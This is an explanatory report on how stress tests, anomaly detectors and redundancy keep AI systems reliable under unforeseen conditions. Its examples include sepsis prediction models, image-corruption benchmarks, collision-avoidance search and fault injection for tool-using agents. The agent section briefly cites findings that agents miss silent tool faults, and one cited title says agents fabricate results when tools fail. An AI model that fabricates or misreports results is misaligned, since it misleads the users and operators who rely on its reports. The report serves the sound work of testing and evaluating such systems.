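# Stress testing, anomaly detection and redundancy: how well they keep AI systems reliable under unforeseen conditions

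## What do the three methods do, and what counts as an unforeseen condition?

Stress testing, anomaly detection and redundancy are engineering methods for limiting harm when a system runs under conditions its makers did not plan for. A stress test puts a system under conditions harder or stranger than normal use to find out whether and how it fails. An anomaly detector scores how unusual an input, an output or an internal state is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Redundancy means having more than one component able to do a job, so that the system can keep working if one fails. Engineers used all three methods long before machine learning, and now apply them to image classifiers, hospital models, coding agents and driverless taxis.

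Systems that learn from data need this protection partly because they often fail silently, as the textbook chapter *Robust AI* points out. They keep producing answers in the usual format, but the answers are wrong, whereas ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides the remedies into work before release, which should prevent failures, and work after release, which should help the system withstand them and recover.

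### One hospital model

COMPOSER is a neural network that researchers at the University of California San Diego built to predict sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection that kills about 11 million people a year. Earlier treatment helps more. Every hour, the program uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to score the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how two emergency departments began using it in December 2022.

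Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, first tested the model on patients from a second hospital, whose records were not used to train it, and on patients admitted to the first hospital after the training period. Before the launch, a team of physicians also reviewed the model's output on live patients in a "silent mode" trial, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. Testing at a new hospital is a mild stress test. The silent trial was closer to a rehearsal, since it could reveal rare problems only if they occurred while it ran.

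The hospital monitored the deployed model at two levels. For each patient, COMPOSER compares the new record with stored examples from its development data and returns "indeterminate" if the match is too poor. In the development study, this happened in roughly 20% of time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with sepsis. For the model as a whole, a dashboard tracks the median of every input against limits derived from the training data, and staff check biweekly how many sepsis cases the model catches and how many of its alerts are correct. A fall in these numbers below preset levels would trigger retraining, but this had not happened when Boussina and colleagues wrote.

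Staff provide the redundancy. An alert goes to a nurse, who decides whether to call a physician. Staff also keep looking for sepsis in the ordinary way whether or not an alert has appeared, so they can still catch it if the model returns no score or the computers are down. Sepsis Watch, a comparable system at Duke University Hospital, was available 99.34% of the time in a six-month pilot, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, which leaves about 29 hours without it.

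A backup protects less if it depends on the system it backs up. Shashikumar and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of users to rely on a system's output instead of searching for information themselves. A patient may get a low score just because many laboratory values are missing, and that score may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have looked harder. The missing data then undermines both the model and the nurse's own check. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several components fail at once because of something they share. As a hardware example, *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 US Federal Aviation Administration directive about the Boeing 787, whose four main generator control units had the same software fault. If a crew powered up all four together and left them on for 248 days, all four would go into failsafe mode at once and the aircraft would lose its AC power.

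In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of the sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% in a statistical projection from the earlier period. The comparison had no randomized control group, and the death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also cannot separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the predictions.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector's detection rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of anomalous cases on which it raises an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal cases on which it does so. Lowering the alarm threshold increases both rates, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing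 gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

None of these numbers tells an operator how likely it is that the alarm now on the screen is real. That also depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are anomalous, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector catches 95 of the 100. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 999,900 normal requests, which is 49,995 false alarms. Of 50,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 500. In general, with detection rate d, false alarm rate f and anomalous share p:

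share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Reviewing one day's alarms at one minute each would take about 835 hours. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector caught all 100 anomalies, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, or one in roughly 10,500 normal requests.

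The same arithmetic applies in hospitals, in a milder form, even though sepsis is a condition the model's makers foresaw. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its vendor says 731 US hospitals use, on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The table gives the results with the threshold set, at each site, to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

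| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (scale 0–100) | False alarm rate | Alerted encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the lowest false alarm rate, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the same Epic model both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis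 began, they found an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they counted every prediction separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were correct. To interpret a high AUROC, readers need to know what the researchers counted as a case and how rare the problem was.

### Three grades of unforeseen condition

Much of what goes wrong after release falls under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes this in medicine as a mismatch between the people whose data researchers used to estimate a statistical link and the people who are supposed to benefit from it. The passage of time alone can cause such a mismatch. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports the results of training a sepsis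 model on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applying it to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one.

In this report, an unforeseen condition is a situation that neither the training data nor the tests were built to represent. It may still be predictable, as changes in patients over a decade are. Unforeseen conditions come in three grades.

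The mildest kind of unforeseen condition is a known problem that is unusually severe. Emergency departments always have some missing laboratory values, and a designer will have allowed for that, but perhaps not for a night when most are missing.

Another kind of unforeseen condition is an unplanned combination of known problems. Epic's developers advise against relying on their model's scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, and every hospital knows that patient numbers surge. But nobody may have planned for a laboratory outage during a surge, which would combine the two problems.

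The hardest grade of unforeseen condition is a kind of trouble nobody listed, such as a disease that did not exist when the model was trained. The US defense research agency DARPA built its SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) around this problem. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the program's definition of novelty covers situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world". Implicit assumptions are especially difficult because a team has no obvious way to write a test for an assumption it has never noticed.

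Good results on more severe versions of a listed condition do not show that a system will handle unlisted kinds of conditions. If a test removes 10%, then 30%, then 60% of the laboratory values, the results form a curve, and an engineer may reasonably extrapolate a little past 60%. But the curve measures only the effect of missing laboratory values, so it gives no information about conditions the test did not vary.

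### Choosing in advance, and how to hide the choice

All three methods are limited by what people think of in advance, because someone has to choose the test, threshold or backup before trouble arises. For example, the four health systems in the table needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's threshold could have set its own far too high or too low. COMPOSER's dashboard compares medians with limits from the training data, and an unusual illness in a few dozen patients may not change a median.

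Researchers partly get round this by hiding some kinds of failure from the designers and then testing on those. The easier way is to withhold categories. According to *NovelCraft* (2022), researchers typically train a detector on some of the available image classes, which they treat as "normal", and then check whether it picks out images from the remaining classes. A stricter way is to have an independent evaluator do the hiding, as in SAIL-ON, where an evaluator with separate funding from DARPA kept the changes secret from the competing teams.

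*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports how a program performed in a test that used the board game Monopoly. Each trial consisted of 100 games. At some point the evaluator changed one thing about the game and left the change in place. The program kept a record of expected rents, dice behavior and other features of the board, and updated it when play did not match. A detection counted only if the program had raised no false alarm before the change.

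When the evaluator changed a quantity already in the game, such as a rent or a mortgage rate, the program detected the change in about 90% of trials at the easy and medium levels and 75% at the hard level. When the evaluator added new classes of object or action, it detected them in 40% to 48% of trials. A changed rent is close to a known kind of trouble at unusual severity, while a new class of action is much closer to an unlisted kind. Using only the results for rents to predict how well the program would detect new classes would therefore have overestimated its detection rate by a factor of about two.

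The program also played worse, winning 76% of its games before any change but 29% after the hard new classes, where the best rival won 43%. When the evaluator made hard changes to the position of properties and to their color sets, the program detected them in only 32% of trials but still won 82% of its games. The rest of a system may therefore work despite some anomalies that its detector misses.

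These results come from a board game, and the teams knew that each trial would contain a change. The evaluators hid their choice of changes from the designers, but they could still test only changes they had imagined themselves. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) sets out the hierarchy they worked from: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

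Designers can handle an unfamiliar condition poorly even when they know it is coming, as a 2019 medical contest showed. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration gave entrants 25,331 labeled images of eight kinds of skin lesion. The test set of 8,238 images included 2,047 in an additional "unknown" category, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Entrants had no examples of this category but knew to expect it; *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, which describes an entry, lists it among the problems to solve. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top 25 algorithms still classed 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant. In a clinic, many of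 those patients would have had needless biopsies. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, although the two sets also differed in ways other than unfamiliar diseases. There is little reason to expect designers without a warning to do better than these entrants did.

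The other way around the difficulty is to wait for an unforeseen event and study the failure afterward. COVID-19 provided such a test for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But total alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The episode does not fit neatly into one grade because it involved both an unlisted disease and a change in the patient population.

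The main advantage of studying real failures is that researchers don't have to imagine the conditions first, as the pandemic shows. But these studies cover only the events that somebody noticed, and they often lack the measurement that would be most useful. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not assess the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been wrong, or they may have been right but too many for the staff to handle. Nurses at the University of Michigan had reported the excess, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

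## How are AI systems stress-tested?

Real emergencies are rare, and staff seldom have time to measure a system's behavior during one, so engineers usually create difficult conditions themselves. They can run the system on a fixed set of altered inputs, use an algorithm to search a simulator for failures, simulate rare events more often than they happen and correct the results for the difference, or break part of the system on purpose. These methods differ in which people or programs choose the conditions, and the conditions chosen largely determine which grades of unforeseen condition a test can cover.

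### Fixed sets of altered inputs

The simplest stress test alters inputs for which the testers know the right answer and counts the system's errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced such a test for image classifiers, ImageNet-C. A program damages the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in 15 ways: three types of noise, four types of blur, four weather and light effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each comes in five severities, so there are 75 altered versions of each photograph. The rules discourage researchers from training a network on these types of damage, so they should be new to the network even though its designers can look them up.

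To score a network on one kind of damage, testers measure its error rate at each of the five severities, add the five rates together, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E is the tested network's error rate and A is AlexNet's. Fog hides objects more than a change in brightness does, and dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps such differences in difficulty from dominating the total. The mean corruption error is the average of the resulting ratios over all 15 kinds of damage.

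ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, meaning that it made 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged across the kinds of damage. The figure was 57% when the brightness changed, 66% in fog and 89% behind simulated frosted glass. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 got 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so it made 55% as many errors. ResNet-50 was better than AlexNet on every kind of damage, but its relative lead was always smaller than on undamaged photographs.

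A network can have a low corruption error simply because it is good at classifying photographs in general. Suppose a new network gets 20% of clean images and 40% of foggy ones wrong, and the baseline gets 40% and 60% wrong. The new network's corruption error is 40/60, or 67%, even though fog added 20 percentage points of error to both. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error first and here gives 20/20, or 100%. They found almost no change in the relative score between AlexNet and the ResNet family, although accuracy on clean images had improved a great deal.

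Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, and their choice is open to objection. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark includes three kinds of noise and four of blur, but no shifted, rotated or partly covered objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich put shifts and rotations into a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which counts how often a network changes its answer between frames of a short sequence. Apart from slight file compression, each ImageNet-C picture also has only one kind of damage, so the benchmark does not cover combinations such as fog and camera shake. ImageNet-C mainly tests the mildest grade of unforeseen condition, a known problem at unusual severity.

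Language offers no obvious dial for severity, so testers of language software have to decide what to vary. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, organized that decision with a method called CheckList. A tester draws up a grid. The rows are abilities the software needs, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. There are three columns, one for each type of test:

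- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make the software rate the complaint as more positive.

The last two types need no labeled data, because the tester only compares the software's answers before and after the change.

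For a minimum functionality test of negation, the tester writes a template, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and a list of fillers for each slot. The program then produces every combination, such as "I didn't love the food". Ten fillers for each slot would give 1,000 sentences. Google's commercial sentiment software, which rates text as positive, neutral or negative, failed on 76.4% of the sentences from this template in tests that began in November 2019. Changing a place name altered its rating in 20.8% of cases.

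Models with these failures could still score well on benchmarks. A version of BERT, a Google language model, was 92.7% accurate on a standard sentiment benchmark but failed 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". RoBERTa, a closely related model, failed only 7.2% of them, although the two models' benchmark scores were about two points apart. All these systems are old, and their failure rates don't show how current language models would perform, but the testing method doesn't depend on these particular systems.

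CheckList still depends on its users to think of what to test, though the grid and templates help. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A template can also combine known difficulties, such as a negation with an irrelevant remark in the middle of the sentence. All three commercial products in the study failed at least 98% of such sentences. CheckList can therefore test for severe versions of known problems and some combinations of them. It tests for an unlisted kind of problem only if a user thinks of adding a row for it, and Ribeiro and colleagues call their own list of abilities a starting point.

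### Searching for the likeliest failure

Many accidents come from fairly ordinary events in an unlucky order, and there are far too many possible orders for anyone to list. Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for the ones that lead to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which Lee and others introduced in 2015, and its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. When ACAS X predicts a conflict, typically 20 to 40 seconds ahead, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed.

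In many domains, testers can easily find some failure by making the circumstances bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the next lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. They treat the search as a sequential decision process, in which a program makes one choice after another and receives a reward that depends on the results.

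The simulator moves forward one second at a time. At each step the encounter is in some state s, which includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The search program then chooses a disturbance x. In these tests, the disturbances are the pilots' own maneuvers, apart from the vertical ones they make in response to an instruction. A statistical model learned from US radar records gives each disturbance a probability density p(x | s). Failure means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search program receives the following rewards:

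- log p(x | s) at each step while the encounter continues
- a fixed bonus, R, if the encounter ends in a near-collision
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point

The logarithms make the program favor likely events. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding up the rewards ranks sequences by their probability. Suppose two three-step sequences both end in a near-collision. The first has step probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, with a product of 0.002. The second has 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, with a product of 0.0005. Their logarithms sum to about −6.2 and −7.6, so the first gets a higher reward. The −d term lets the program distinguish a close miss from a wide one before it has found any collision. If R is large enough, the program first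 looks for a collision and then for more likely ways to reach it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the testers could not read its internal state. Instead, they had the search program choose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the program can return to any earlier point by replaying them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices, returns most often to branches that have scored well, and sometimes tries ones it has rarely explored.

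Lee and colleagues ran the program from 100 starting positions for two aircraft, with 2,000 search iterations for each. It found a near-collision from 18 of the starting positions, while ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is not an estimate of collision risk, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble and the program then searched for the worst outcomes. In a separate evaluation with random encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters.

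In one encounter it found, ACAS X instructed the first aircraft to climb while it was above the second. The simulated pilot responded after five seconds, the delay the model assumes. By then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the first began its climb from below the second. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilots again needed time to respond, and the near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning toward each other, which shortened the time available. None of these events is strange by itself, and Lee and colleagues report that a single cause rarely explained a near-collision.

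Searches with three aircraft reached a near-collision from 25 of 100 starting positions. In several of these near-collisions, the aircraft exchanged coordination messages in pairs, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three flew at the same vertical rate. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem.

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace, by having the program search for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 that led to a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and 22 that led to one under TCAS but not under ACAS X. This kind of search is useful before an update, since a new version can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not.

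Adaptive stress testing is well suited to finding unplanned combinations of events, because the algorithm rather than the engineer chooses their order and timing. But engineers decide what the simulator can vary. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually obeyed every instruction, so the search could not find a failure that began with a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the system. Finding no failure also does not prove that none exists, so for the other 82 starting positions, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it.

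### Making rare events common

A search of this kind shows how a system might fail but not how often it will. Testers can estimate a failure rate by running random simulations and counting the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. If one encounter in 5,700 ends in a near-collision, they would need to simulate about 570,000 encounters to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the estimate.

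Importance sampling reduces this number. Testers deliberately make dangerous events more common in the simulation, and then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If p(x) is the probability of a scenario x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from N runs is:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 trips, and a self-driving car crashes in 2% of those trips and in no others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 trips. Ten thousand ordinary simulations would produce 0.2 crashes on average, so most testers would see none and learn little.

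Now the testers make the car ahead brake hard in half of 10,000 simulated trips, and about 100 trips end in a crash. Each crash gets the weight 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002, which is again 1 in 50,000. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5 million trips to be as precise, roughly 500 times as many.

With this speed-up, the estimate is correct only if the altered simulation can produce every kind of failure that can happen. Suppose the car also crashes whenever an unlit obstacle lies in the road, which happens once in 100,000 trips, and the testers left obstacles out. The true crash rate is then 3 in 100,000, but the estimate stays near 2 in 100,000 however many trips they run, and more runs make it look more certain. The normal probabilities must also be right. If drivers brake hard once in 500 trips,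 twice as often as the testers assumed, the estimate for crashes involving hard braking is half what it should be.

Choosing q is easy in the example because there is only one dangerous event. In real traffic, a crash may depend on dozens of maneuvers by several cars, and nobody can set all their probabilities by hand. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training also used in adaptive stress testing, could learn them, but crashes are so rare that almost all the training data would be uninformative. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues remove the uneventful moments from the data used to train the program that controls the surrounding cars. The program learns when one of those cars should do something risky, and the weights correct the crash estimate for the extra risk. *A Risk-Field Enhanced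 Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this work as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose failures.

With this method, a learned program picks the dangerous maneuvers, but engineers still supply the traffic model. The method can produce rare and severe versions of modeled behavior, and combinations of them. An event of a kind that the traffic model cannot produce will never occur in simulation, however much the testers speed it up. Testers also have to decide how many failure-free runs are enough, and importance sampling reduces the computation needed but does not settle that question.

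### Breaking parts on purpose

Another approach is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break a component of the system, rather than change its inputs, and observe how the rest responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that they don't wait for real faults because many are too rare, too dependent on timing, or too dangerous to reproduce on a running service. Netflix made a version of this well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random to check that the service replaces them automatically. In the procedure described in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), engineers state what they expect the system to withstand, inject a fault into the live service, and compare the result with the expectation. Amazon and Microsoft have also adopted the practice, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated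 Chaos Engineering* (2025).

Researchers now apply the same idea to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, or tools. An agent booking a flight may call one tool to search and another to confirm the booking. Either tool may time out, reject a call because it has received too many, or return only part of an answer.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It varies how many times the agent repeats a task, how far the wording of the request departs from the original, and how often tools fail. At the medium fault setting, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong. A quarter of these faults are timeouts, a quarter are temporary refusals because of too many requests, and the rest are partial answers, renamed data fields and out-of-date data. A program checks the final state of the simulated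 service, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight, so an agent gets no credit for merely reporting success.

With a fixed fault rate per call, longer tasks are more likely to have a fault. Scheduling tasks took about two calls and travel tasks about five. If faults are independent, a two-call task has a 32% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.825²) and a five-call task has a 62% chance.

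The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models by now. With Gemini, rewording the requests reduced the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. In a separate comparison of fault types, agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate-limit errors. Gupta concludes that rate-limit errors do the most damage, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

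Gupta also compared two ways of organizing an agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step after a failed attempt in which the agent writes down what went wrong. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance, so the result isn't evidence that reflection helps. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable.

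Most of these faults produce an error message, but a tool that returns a plausible wrong answer gives the agent no such signal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two situations using six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each trial had at most one fault. In the "loud" trials, the agent got an error message because a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter name. In the "quiet" trials, the call succeeded but returned an altered result, such as a number moved up or down by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The agent might, for example, read a fuel level larger than the tank can hold. A language model that did not know which trials contained faults then judged from the agent's text whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

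Agents treated 91.3% of loud faults as problems but only 58.8% of quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials in which nothing was wrong, so some of their apparent successes with quiet faults were probably coincidence. The rates for the three kinds of loud fault were within one percentage point of each other, even though each kind requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that the agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result. If so, agents provide little protection against the tool failures that an operator's error counts also miss.

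Two possible remedies did not improve fault detection in these trials. Models that reason at length before acting had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their simpler counterparts. When Kraishan told one pair of models to check every result against what they expected, their detection of quiet faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

How much damage a quiet fault appears to do also depends on how the tester measures it. Kraishan checked whether the simulated service ended in the same state as in a run without faults. Two fault-free runs of the same model matched 63.3% of the time, and a run with a quiet fault matched a fault-free run almost as often, 60.4% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. But even when the states matched, the agent may have told its user the wrong number.

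*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses with newer models. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and gives every model the same faulty responses. Later tools use the results of earlier ones, which is probably one reason a wrong value does more harm. Some faults are temporary and go away if the agent tries again, while permanent ones require it to find another route or, if none exists, to stop in an orderly way. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed with a standard prompt and with one that warned them of possible failures.

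| Model and prompt | No fault | Error message, temporary | Error message, permanent | Wrong data, temporary | Wrong data, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, failure-aware | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, failure-aware | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

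The prompt made a large difference here, unlike in Kraishan's trials, but the two results do not contradict each other because the tasks, models and wording all differed. A warning also changes what the test measures, since an agent that expects tool failures no longer faces a wholly unforeseen condition. Entrants in the skin-lesion contest similarly knew that an unknown category was coming. The standard prompt is therefore the better guide to failures the agent has not been warned about. Even with the warning, both models failed more than half of the tasks with wrong data.

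Testers also need to know what the agent could have found out, because an uncorrected error shows poor checking only if the agent had a chance to correct it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same way but provide different evidence. In one run, a later tool call may reveal the correct value in time for the agent to fix its mistake, while in another the correct value may appear only after the agent has acted, or never.

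In all these agent benchmarks, a person wrote the list of faults, and a program or a fixed rule decided when each one would occur. Fault injection therefore tests known faults at high rates. It also tests some unplanned combinations, because a fault can occur at an awkward point in a task and ReliabilityBench varies the wording of the request. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* presents ChaosEater, a system in which language models also define the expected behavior and plan which faults to inject. A language model may well suggest a fault that a particular team had overlooked. It is less clear that it would suggest one that no engineer has described, since it learned about faults mostly from what engineers have written.

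## Do stress tests reveal failures their designers did not have in mind?

A stress test can surprise the people who chose its conditions, as happened when changing a place name altered the ratings given by Google's sentiment software. Such tests would be more useful if models that did well under the tested conditions also did well under untested ones. Researchers can check for this by putting the same models through several kinds of stress test and comparing the scores.

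### Identical training, different weaknesses

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison with models that ought to be interchangeable. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as its starting values. Engineers usually treat the seed as unimportant, because networks trained from different seeds get almost the same score on held-out data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on such data. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other data, and the experiments tested whether they do.

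Many failures under new conditions have a cause other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks predicted cancer in the training data, any network trained on those images to be as accurate as possible would learn to use them. Testing one copy would therefore reveal the defect in all of them, whereas underspecification can give each copy its own defects.

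The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. It also used 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network that Google had first trained on about 300 million images. The BiT copies shared this first stage of training and differed only in the random choices made during a second, shorter stage. D'Amour and colleagues tested all the copies on ImageNet-C at its highest severity and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

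| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 percentage points. Training on far more images made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still varied. On photographs with altered contrast, they varied more than ResNet-50's.

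The copies that scored well on one kind of damage did not reliably score well on another. None of the correlations was clearly different from zero, but with only 50 copies the experiment could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3.

D'Amour and colleagues ran a larger experiment with clearer results. They trained 100 versions of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The stress tests included some that added spelling errors, negations or antonyms. Another, HANS, used sentence pairs on which models fail if they assume that a sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. Scores on two versions of the antonym test, which drew on different genres of text, had a correlation of 0.8, while scores on HANS had correlations of between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on the other stress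 tests. The high correlation suggests that these tests measure stable differences between models rather than noise, and the low correlations suggest that most of those differences are specific to the kind of stress.

The medical models showed the same pattern. Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease were similarly accurate on images from camera types in their training data, but their accuracy varied more on images from a new type. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a model that predicts kidney injury by changing the recorded time of day and removing some laboratory tests from its input. Two versions that differed only in their random seeds changed their decisions, but mostly about different patients.

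These experiments are a good argument for stress testing, because ordinary tests could not distinguish the copies. They also show the risk of relying on a single stress test, since a team that picks the copy with the best pixelation score has little reason to expect it to handle blur better than the others. The result also applies only to the copy the team tested. COMPOSER's operators planned to retrain the model if its accuracy fell, and the new version would need its own stress tests.

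### From artificial damage to new photographs

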